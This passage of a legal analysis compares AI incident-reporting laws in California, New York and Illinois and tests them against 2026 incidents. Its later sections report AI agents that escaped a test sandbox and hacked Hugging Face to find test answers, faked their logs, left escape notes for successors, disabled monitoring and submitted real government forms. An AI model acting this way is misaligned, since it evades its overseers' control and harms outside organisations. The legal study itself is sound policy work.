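| Autonomous behaviour | "other than at the request of a user" | Same wording |
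| Loss or misuse of weights | Six events, from theft to escape | The same six, in the same order |
| Failed controls | "technical or administrative controls" | "any technical or administrative controls" |
| Unauthorised use | Only "to cause or materially enable critical harm" | Any unauthorised use |

Apart from the change from "covered model or covered model derivative" to "frontier model", the four listed items differ from SB 1047's by one added word and seven deleted ones. The added word, "any", makes it easier to argue that the failure of a single control is enough.

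The deletion matters more because it widened the item on unauthorised use. SB 1047's version would not have covered the earlier example of a researcher who tests whether a model will design a pathogen and then deletes the answer. New York's would have, provided that the answer was evidence of a greater risk than the developer had thought. The developer would not have had to report somebody using a stolen password to write cover letters, because that use, though also unauthorised, would not have been evidence of a greater risk.

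The drafters changed more in the surrounding definitions. New York's "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The drafters dropped SB 1047's separate item on cyberattacks and its catch-all for comparable harms. As under SB 53, a blackout that people caused by following a model's instructions would probably not have counted.

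New York also limited harm that another person inflicts. Such harm counted against a developer only if

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it;
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities;
- better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

This could have complicated the reporting of thefts. A company whose model weights were stolen despite excellent security could have argued that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the thief's later attack, so the attack would not be a critical harm and the theft would not be evidence of an increased risk of one. Unlike SB 1047's definition of an incident, New York's came close to depending on how careful the developer had been, which a company can hardly determine in three days.

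In other respects the bill improved on SB 1047. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model became its large developer, which closed a gap SB 1047 had left. The bill also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. But it did not mention derivatives, so a developer might have disputed whether an incident involving a fine-tuned copy affected "the frontier model".

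New York's bill required reports to go to two offices, the state Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Unlike SB 1047, it listed what the reports had to contain: the date, the reasons the event qualified as a safety incident, and a short and plain description. SB 53 requires the same three things in nearly the same words, and New York's legislature passed its bill about three months before California's passed SB 53. California's drafters may have borrowed from New York, though the similarity is the only evidence.

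The New York bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, whether or not the violation had harmed anyone. Like SB 1047, it did not exempt incident reports from its state's public-records law.

### The bargain with the Governor

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, the enactment date in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), after reaching an agreement to change it. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislative leaders then pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the changes the governor wants. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance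 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025), Hochul's proposal gave companies 15 days to report, as SB 53 does, and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened. The points legislative leaders won back included the 72-hour deadline and the requirement to report when a company reasonably believed an incident had happened.

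The amendment, S8828, reached the Senate on January 8, 2026. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it on March 11 and that Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article. It defines a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, with the same four kinds, three of which require harm.

The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. If it became law on December 19, that day was March 19, 2026. The amendment that postponed the text's effect to January 1, 2027 came eight days later, so New York's version of SB 1047's list seems to have been in force for about a week. That week is unlikely to have made any difference, since the legislature had already passed the replacement.

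The earlier nerve agent example illustrates what each side won. In it, the company discovers on March 2 that its model's weights were stolen, the attack happens on June 1, and the police tell the company about the model's role on June 20.

Under New York's June 2025 text, the report would probably have been due on March 5, the same day as under SB 1047. Under the amended act it is probably due on June 23, three days after the call from the police. Under SB 53 it is due on July 5 or July 13, depending on what counts as discovery. The deadline the legislators won brings the report forward by 12 to 20 days compared with California's rule, but the definition they accepted delays it by 110 days compared with the June text, until after the attack. If nobody had been hurt, the amended act would not have required a report of the theft. The Governor gained much more from the compromise than the legislators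 did, measured by the effect on how early the state hears of a danger.

### When New York's 72 hours start

Two accounts of New York's amended law differ on when the 72 hours start, and each is right about part of the text. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which they start when a developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. Route Fifty reports that a reasonable belief that one occurred is enough.

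The amended section 1422(3), as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), requires a developer to report within 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. As under SB 1047, the facts supporting a reasonable belief will nearly always come before a determination, and the better reading is that the 72 hours start at whichever comes first. A company that waits for its investigators' formal finding is therefore likely to report late.

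"Determination" replaced the June text's "learning of the safety incident". The drafters may have taken the word from the state's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, which also counts 72 hours from a determination. The Department of Financial Services, which will receive the AI incident reports, already enforces that regulation. The drafters did not say whose determination counts, but it is presumably the developer's. The word could matter in the rare case where a company decides that an incident has happened before it has good grounds for thinking so, because its 72 hours would start with that decision.

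However, the trigger helps less than it did in June 2025, because the developer must now have reason to believe that harm is involved as well as a theft or a loss of control. This added requirement doesn't apply to cases of deception.

### What New York does with a report

A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It must set up a way for developers and the public to submit them, with space for the three items in the June text and for whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the optional updates are the same as California's.

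Under this arrangement, the office that receives incident reports is separate from the official who sues. The office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General "as appropriate", but it decides whether to do so. The amended act also exempts incident reports, including any copies the office sends to other parts of government, from the state's public-records law.

New York's law improves on SB 53 in two smaller ways. A developer that follows a federal reporting standard instead of New York's own must send the state's office a copy of each report, which California does not require. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law, which could include changes to the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, the yearly advice covers only which models and developers the law should apply to.

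The office also has a general power to make rules under section 1429. It "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information from after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to require the follow-up reports that the act leaves optional. It is less certain that it could also require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody. The stated purpose of such rules, to "facilitate safety and transparency", is broad enough to cover those reports, but a developer would argue that the legislature deliberately repealed a definition that included those thefts, and a court might well agree.

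The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are a tenth of those the legislature passed in June, though eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* presents them as the law's "real shock". As in California, the fines apply only to large frontier developers. A developer may blame somebody else for an incident. Berman and Oberfield credit the Governor with making this clear, but the June bill already had a similar clause.

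### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It defines a critical safety incident as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do, but has a simpler rule for when the reporting period starts. The only trigger is that the developer has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. This is the cleanest version of the rule in these texts. SB 1047's other trigger, actual knowledge, added almost nothing, and New York's "determination" trigger has mainly caused confusion.

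In Illinois, the developer must report within 72 hours to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency (the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security). The report must contain the same three items that New York's June 2025 text requires. The agency must create a reporting form that also covers internal use.

Illinois also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The developer must report to the appropriate authority, which depends on the incident and may be a local police force. A developer that has called the police must still send the ordinary report. A statement from Illinois Senate Democrats instead describes the 24-hour limit as a shorter deadline for reporting to the same two offices that receive the ordinary report.

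The Illinois Attorney General receives the reports and alone can sue over late ones, as under SB 1047. The public will not be able to get the reports under the state's Freedom of Information Act. The maximum fines match New York's and also apply only to large frontier developers.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The audits start in 2028, a year after the reporting duty takes effect. They will check that duty only indirectly, because auditors must examine compliance with section 10, which covers safety frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report is in section 15. A framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could criticise a developer that had ignored its own procedure. SB 1047 would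 have required the auditor to record a late report as a violation.

Unlike New York's law, the Illinois act does not give the agency a general power to make rules in its operative sections. It gives the agency particular tasks, such as creating the reporting form and naming any federal standard that developers may follow instead. From 2029 the agency must also recommend any changes to the act in an annual report. If the definition proves too narrow, the General Assembly will probably have to amend it.

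### Documented influence and likeness of wording

Both New York and Illinois drew on SB 53. eWEEK quotes Hochul's announcement that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", and MultiState describes the amendment as replacing much of the RAISE Act with similar text from California's law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois's law builds on those of California and New York. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that legislators "largely modeled" it on those laws, apart from the audits.

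None of these statements mentions SB 1047, and neither do the New York and Illinois texts, so the case for its influence rests on the wording. The 72-hour deadline is weak evidence because several cybersecurity laws use it, and MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compared New York's deadline to breach reporting, not to SB 1047. The definition is much stronger evidence. Two groups of drafters working separately would not both have listed theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and escape in that order, and placed the list between the same items on autonomous behaviour and failed controls.

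The list was in the RAISE Act from the start. The New York State Senate's text of the bill as introduced already has the condition about demonstrable evidence and the opening item on autonomous behaviour, but not the "known incidence of critical harm", which legislators added before June. New York's drafters therefore started with California's vetoed wording, or with a draft that both states used, and then corrected it. The texts do not show who supplied that wording. It could have been legislative staff, an advocacy group or an adviser who worked on both bills.

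Illinois probably got its wording from New York. The Illinois act's phrase about facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief is in SB 1047 and in both versions of New York's RAISE Act, but not in SB 53. The Illinois act also requires developers to "report" an incident, then lists in the next sentence what "the disclosure" shall include. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act has a nearly identical sentence, where "disclosure" fits better because that version required developers to "disclose" incidents. The amended RAISE Act has no such sentence. The Illinois drafters therefore seem to have worked with New York's superseded bill as well as the newer laws, though no statement by them confirms this.

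### The five texts side by side

In the table, "harm required" means that an incident counts only if somebody has already been harmed. The recipients listed are for ordinary reports, while 24-hour notices go to the police or another suitable authority.

| | Term used | Harm required? | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Artificial intelligence safety incident | No, but the risk of critical harm must demonstrably increase | Learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Attorney General | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%; only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
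| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Cal OES | $1 million; large developers only |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Safety incident | No, but there must be demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | $10 million, then $30 million |
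| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million; large developers only |

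## Would the AI incidents of 2026 have had to be reported?

SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. A California official said the breach fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it. He is probably right, but only if the breach itself made a disaster more likely, rather than just revealing an existing danger.

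### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

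The agents ran on at least two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated environment with no route to the open internet. The agents escaped, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local's summary of an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

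Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged an earlier warning sign, irregular activity it detected in May. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about others. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. It also quotes a report that monitoring systems had become disconnected in earlier tests.

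OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Investigators at METR and Redwood Research cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

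### The answer under SB 53

At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but it explains little about this case, in which an AI company's own models carried out the attack.

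Mission Local does not give Snow's reasons. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already set out the likely ones in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm at least as serious as bodily injury. The breach had injured nobody and had done limited financial damage. The fourth kind, a model's deception of its own developer, has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of them but doubted that it met them all.

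**Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. They might also have been using every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. In July nobody outside the company could tell which. METR's report in late August, published after Snow gave his answer, supplied better evidence. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor agents, so the faked entries make this condition much easier to satisfy.

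SB 53 does not cover deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the law's deception category, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply, because nothing suggested that the test's designers had considered an attack on a real company.

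A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April is closer to what the exclusion describes. A researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. If the model had deceived Anthropic's monitoring to get out, Anthropic could have argued that the test was designed to elicit that deception. But the argument might not have covered everything Mythos did, since the model also built a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

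The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet. They argued that autonomous hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in AI do too. A breach with no injuries and little financial cost also falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers disasters in which a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both on a smaller scale. If the deception category applied only after a full-scale disaster, it would add almost nothing to the category for catastrophic harm.

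OpenAI's own statements also support the case for reporting. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). After making these statements, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the incident demonstrated no material increase in risk. But it could argue that its warning was about highly capable agents in general, while SB 53 requires the deception itself to demonstrate the risk. On this argument, a faked log shows that a model will hide what it does, but not that a billion-dollar disaster has become materially more likely.

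The breach therefore came closer to qualifying than Snow's answer suggests, and whether it qualified depends on the condition about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on July 20, its report would have been due by August 4, six days before the hearing. If it found the faked logs later, it would have had 15 days from that discovery. Arnold and Llerena considered such conditions circular because a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception, or what it implies about risk, without the information that reporting is supposed to produce.

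Under the July 2025 text of SB 53, the faked logs would very probably have triggered the reporting duty, because that version did not yet require deception to demonstrate an increased catastrophic risk. Hugging Face's repair costs might also have done so, as property damage from a loss of control.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the public-records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Neither Mission Local nor KQED mentions a company filing one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even if no company has filed a report, that would not prove that companies were breaking the law, because so few incidents meet the definition.

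### Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, so he had reasons to defend it. He may have meant the bill as a whole, including its audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The reporting duty would have applied only if the breach met every part of the definition of an AI safety incident.

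At least one of the models would have had to be a covered model or a derivative of one. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million would still have applied in July 2026. The public does not know exactly which models were involved, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, so their size can only be inferred. A leading company's newest models very probably exceeded 10^26 operations by then.

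Whether the cost threshold was met is slightly less certain because computing prices have been falling, but OpenAI would have known its own figures and could have checked within an hour.

Neither the missing safety filters nor the fact that one model was unreleased would have taken the models outside the reporting duty.

The duty applied to incidents "affecting" a covered model. OpenAI might have argued that this incident affected Hugging Face instead, but a court would have been unlikely to accept that. The first item in the definition of a safety incident is a model's autonomous behaviour, which usually affects something other than the model, so OpenAI's reading would have left that item with almost nothing to cover.

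Two of the four listed means fit. One is autonomous behaviour that no user requested. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agents to hack targets inside a test, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A user who sets a goal has not requested every crime that might serve it, so this means would fit even if OpenAI had replied that it requested a solution to the test and the agents merely chose how to find one.

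The escape was also a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" under most meanings of "critical". The sandbox was supposed to keep models with no safety filters off the internet, and it failed completely.

The other two means do not fit the breach well. Accounts of it describe agents that reached the internet, not model weights that left OpenAI, and no person misused the models to cause critical harm. But one listed means was enough, so Wiener is right that there was more than one pathway. Whichever means applied, the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

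### Did the breach increase the risk of a critical harm?

The reporting duty depends on whether the breach made mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely, not on how much damage it did at Hugging Face.

The strongest argument for reporting is that the breach was riskier than the test OpenAI had planned. Agents confined to a working sandbox have almost no chance of damaging a hospital or a power company. But for about two and a half days in July, hundreds of agents with their safety filters off had internet access without OpenAI's knowledge. They had already done something that would be a serious crime if a human did it, and had harmed a bystander to do better on a test. They had also broken into a platform from which many people download models and data, so any tampering there could have spread.

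On this view, the breach increased the risk of harm by putting the models where they could do damage, as well as revealing that they were dangerous. The increase was real even if it lasted less than three days. The state could have shown it from OpenAI's own records of what the sandbox was for and when it failed.

The best argument against a duty to report is that the agents broke into a software platform to look for the answers to a test. Nothing in the accounts of the breach suggests that they approached a power grid or a weapons laboratory, or that doing so would have helped them. An intrusion into a software platform raises the chance of more intrusions, but SB 1047 required a provable increase in the chance of a disaster. OpenAI could also have argued that the models had the same abilities and tendencies on July 10 as on July 14. The breach revealed a danger that already existed, and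 SB 1047's definition did not cover incidents that only revealed a danger.

The case for reporting is stronger, mainly because the agents' greater freedom of action increased the risk to others even though their abilities had not changed. OpenAI's argument about the agents' narrow aims concerns how much the risk increased, and the final text set no minimum increase. That argument would have been much stronger if the drafters had kept the word "materially" from the April 2024 version.

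The escape qualifies on either reading of "by means of". It was a listed event, and it raised the risk of a disaster that a model would cause through autonomous behaviour.

Wiener's claim is therefore more likely right than wrong, but the text of SB 1047 did not make it certain. Whether this kind of incident must be reported depends on the condition about demonstrable risk under SB 1047 and the condition about catastrophic risk under SB 53. The two conditions favor different answers because SB 53 requires a material increase in risk and, for this kind of incident, deception as well.

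### When the 72 hours would have ended

The deadline depends on what OpenAI knew and when. In the table, July 6 is an invented date that stands for the weeks before the attack.

| What might have started the 72 hours | Report due | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| July 6: an employee sees evidence that agents have left the sandbox | July 9, two days before the attack began | Somebody at OpenAI must actually have learned the facts |
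| July 16: Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous agent attacked it | July 19 | The agent could have belonged to anyone |
| July 20: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | July 23 | None, since a reasonable belief was enough |

July 20 is the latest defensible start for the 72-hour period. The period could have started earlier if Hugging Face had already told OpenAI something that connected the attack to OpenAI's test.

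If the 72 hours started on July 20, SB 1047 would have given the state little more than a formal notice and perhaps a reason to ask questions. OpenAI announced its agents' role on July 21, two days before the report would have been due. The bill did not specify what a report had to contain, so the company could have sent the Attorney General less than it had already published.

The duty could have made a difference before the attack. The complaint's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two situations that SB 1047 treated differently. If nobody read the logs that contained the signs, OpenAI would not have learned of them and the 72-hour deadline would not have started. If an engineer read the logs, understood that agents had reached the internet and carried on with the tests, the deadline would have started. The escape alone would have counted as an incident, because the definition did not require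 an attack.

The notes that an agent reportedly left for its successors might also have been reportable. Instructions for escaping make a later escape more likely, so the notes would have increased the danger as well as revealing it. A report could have reached the Attorney General before July 11, depending on when OpenAI found the notes and whether it could have shown that they raised the risk of a disaster, not just of another breach of its own rules.

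### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed further incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued five AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes several of these incidents, including one in which a model accessed an Australian government healthcare database. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, in International Business Times UK, dates OpenAI's access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack.

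The Australian incident was a serious breach of privacy, but it could have fallen outside both laws. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody is known to have suffered physical injury and reading a foreign government's data does not in itself deceive OpenAI. SB 1047 might not have required one either. The agent acted autonomously, but if it only read records, it is hard to see how it made mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely. The state could have repeated the argument that any uncontrolled agent on the internet is a risk, but the argument would have been much weaker here than for hundreds of agents attacking together.

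Anthropic's case is different because its tests were misconfigured. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches in July, along with the fact that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. If a set-up mistake directed a model to attack a real company, the model was arguably doing what its user had requested, and SB 1047's item on autonomous behaviour would not have applied.

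The item on failed controls might still have covered Anthropic's incidents, because a developer that tests hacking skills relies on the test set-up to keep the attacks away from real targets. The malicious package is the best evidence of increased risk, since it ran on 15 systems outside the test. But that is far less serious than an attack on critical infrastructure, so Anthropic would have had a reasonable argument against reporting. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

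An incident with no outside victim may have been a stronger case for reporting under SB 1047 than either of these. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. An agent with that access might be able to switch off safeguards or reach model weights. If it reached the weights, the item on weights would also have applied, because it covered any "unauthorized access" and did not require the intruder to be human. Under SB 53, the same events would have been reportable only if they injured somebody or fell into the deception category.

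A discovery that OpenAI reported in early October may best fit that deception category. Agents that the company used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for evaluations. Suppressing an alert also looks more like deceiving a developer than breaking into another company does. Whether OpenAI had to tell Cal OES would again depend on the condition about catastrophic risk.

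The advocacy groups' November complaint also mentions a false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. SB 1047 would not have required the developer to report this incident, because a false tip about one crime does not make a mass disaster more likely. SB 53 could have required the developer to report it if the model was out of the developer's control and officers acting on the tip had injured somebody.

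### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack and a range of other incidents.

The caption of the Attorney General's complaint cites two laws, neither written for AI. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

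The nuisance claim resembles the argument the state would have needed under SB 1047. The lawsuit raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). None of these attacks has happened, so California has to persuade a court that the testing created a real danger of them. A ruling in its favour would suggest that a court can accept such an argument on these facts, though it would not settle what "demonstrably increases the risk" meant in a vetoed bill.

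The complaint does not appear to rely on SB 53. Neither of its two claims is brought under that act, and neither its opening pages nor International Business Times UK's description of the claims mentions it. The state could still use the act indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A claim based on a failure to report, however, would again depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident, which Cal OES had already decided in OpenAI's favour.

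California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting its testing would probably matter more than either sum.

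OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. In the complaint, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. Its spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

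No court has ruled on the allegations. International Business Times UK cautions that the 80 cases are losses of control the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many would have met SB 1047's definition, or whether any met SB 53's.

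## How wide should the reporting duty be, and what can a state do with the reports?

Cal OES defended its answer on the Hugging Face breach by saying that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Critics argue that the law covers too few incidents, that its 15-day deadline is too long, and that a report gives officials too little to act on, though few of them want every such incident reported. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

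### Before or after somebody is hurt

One argument for a high threshold is that a low one would produce too many reports. AI agents often do unexpected things, most of them trivial, such as renaming a user's folders. If a state required a report of each one, an important report might go unread among thousands. A low threshold could also discourage testing, because a company can avoid having dangerous behaviour to report by not looking for it. Arnold and Llerena want wider reporting but accept a version of this argument. They say that if a duty depends on what a risk assessment finds, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by doing it badly or skipping it.

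SB 53 mostly avoids both problems by requiring death or injury for most reports. But deaths and injuries are the events a government is most likely to hear about anyway. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. It lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. A state that hears only about injuries can do little of this, because it never learns how often safeguards failed without anyone getting hurt.

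A lower threshold would not necessarily produce more reports than officials could read. If five companies each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the number that OpenAI disclosed to California's Attorney General, officials would receive 400 reports, fewer than two per working day. That would be a lot for one analyst, but a small team could read them all.

A low threshold can also be clear. SB 1047's test of demonstrable risk was hard to apply, but whether somebody stole a model's weights is usually a plain question of fact. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, such a theft was enough to require a report.

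Arnold and Llerena would return to that approach for model theft and loss of control, which they want companies to report even if no harm follows. They would also require companies to report information likely to change how officials or the public understand the risks, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. This second requirement would bring back much of the vagueness, because a company would have to guess what officials would find surprising. They suggest giving an agency a narrow power to refine the list by regulation, which would help, but only once the agency had written the rules.

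A federal definition from October 2026 offers another way to decide which incidents a reporting duty should cover. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA on what the Trump administration calls a "super intelligence control incident". In such an incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these actions compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

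An example from Anthropic shows how much the choice of definition matters. During a test, the company told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. SB 53 would not require a report, since nobody was injured and, on these facts, the model did not deceive Anthropic. SB 1047 would not have required one either, because the applications did not make mass casualties more likely. But Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident, and he is probably right, although a company could dispute whether 20 incomplete applications are "significant".

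The federal definition would be a poor replacement for a state's whole list. It concerns what agents do, so it excludes human theft of a model's weights, as well as cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause. Its advantage is that engineers could apply it from their own logs and instructions, without estimating the chance of a disaster. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies.

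Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise, favored by some, that would require companies to report only the gravest events and leave near misses to voluntary reports. This would limit the burden and the fear of punishment. Early experience in the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, gives some reason to doubt that the compromise would produce enough reports. OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty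 about the scope of the duty may be partly to blame.

Three incidents at one company suggest that a company unsure whether to report may stay silent, but they are weak evidence about how often companies fail to report. A voluntary scheme would always allow companies to stay silent.

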